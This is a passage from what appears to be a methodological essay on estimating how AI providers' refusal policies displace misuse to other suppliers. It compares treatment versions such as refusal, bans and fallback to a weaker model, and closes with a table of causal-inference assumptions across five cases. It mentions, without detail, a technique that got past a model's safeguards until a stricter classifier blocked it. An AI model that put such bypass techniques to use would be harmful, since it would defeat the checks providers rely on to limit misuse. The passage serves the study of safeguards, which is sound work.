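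Some of these changes are hard to reverse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) makes this point about models that people have already shared. If a safeguard prompts someone to publish an unguarded model, removing the safeguard won't make that model disappear, so researchers can't assume that misuse would return to its earlier pattern if provider A turned its filter off.

### Several treatments behind one refusal policy

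SUTVA rules out hidden versions of the treatment as well as interference. Hettinger and colleagues note that the soda tax violated the rule against hidden versions because stores chose how much of the tax to pass on to customers. Versions of a refusal policy can differ more. The provider may decline a request, ban the account or send the request to a weaker model, and each gives the user a different reason to leave.

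Anthropic announced a fallback to a weaker model with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 can also refuse such requests outright, depending on how it is set up. Some trusted organisations get Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards, instead of Fable 5. Anthropic kept the fallback to Opus for Fable 5.1.

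How a researcher should count a fallback depends on whether the unit of study is the model or the provider. A request that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and gets an answer is displacement between models. In a study of providers, the same request stayed with one company, and counting it as prevented would overstate the own effect. The answer may also be less useful to an attacker, so the request needs its own harm weight. Users who receive some help may be less likely to try another company than users who receive none.

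Averaging over the versions of refusal can bias predictions in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of users move to a rival when a provider refuses them with a message, and 90% move when it bans them. If the provider sends 200 users a message and bans 100, the average is 63%. A company that only declined requests would overestimate its own displacement if it used that figure, and one that banned everyone would underestimate it. Recording what each user received and estimating a separate rate for each version would avoid this bias. But banned users have usually done something worse, so comparing the rates wouldn't show the effect of the ban itself unless the provider assigned the versions at random.

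The versions can also change during a study. Fable 5 was unavailable until 9 June, available with its original safeguards until 12 June, and then suspended, so a monthly count for June would combine three different situations. It returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work.

Fable 5 had safeguards from its first day, so there is also no earlier period in which the public used the model without them. Difference-in-differences can't estimate the effect of safeguards that arrive with a model. It could in principle estimate the effect of the stricter July classifier, but only three days of earlier use are available for comparison.

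### The cases compared

In the table, "partly" means the assumption held for some of the people, places or periods studied. The last column gives the likely error in the estimated displacement rate when the assumption fails. The deepfake and cyber cases most resemble the misuse that AI providers try to prevent, but they meet fewer of the assumptions than the soda tax and Italy's ban.

| Assumption | Soda tax | Adult websites | Italy's ban | Deepfake models | Cyber misuse | Error in the displacement rate |
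|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch only to nearby alternatives | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Fails | Fails | Too low |
| Some comparison group is untouched | Holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Fails | No comparison made | Too low |
| Users had one provider beforehand | Unknown | Probably fails | Mostly holds | Unknown | Fails | Either direction |
| Nobody acts early | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Holds | Fails | Unknown | Usually too low |
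| Use is visible where it lands | Partly | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Too low |
| All users switch alike | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Fails | Either direction |
| Displaced use does equal harm | Holds | Unknown | Not relevant | Holds for exact copies | Fails | None, but the net harm is wrong |
| Other suppliers keep their policies | Holds | Holds until 2024 | Mostly holds | Fails | Probably fails | Too low if rivals copy, too high if they relax |
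| No new supply appears | Probably holds | Holds for some weeks | Unknown | Fails | Probably fails | Too low in short studies |
| The treatment has one version | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Either direction |
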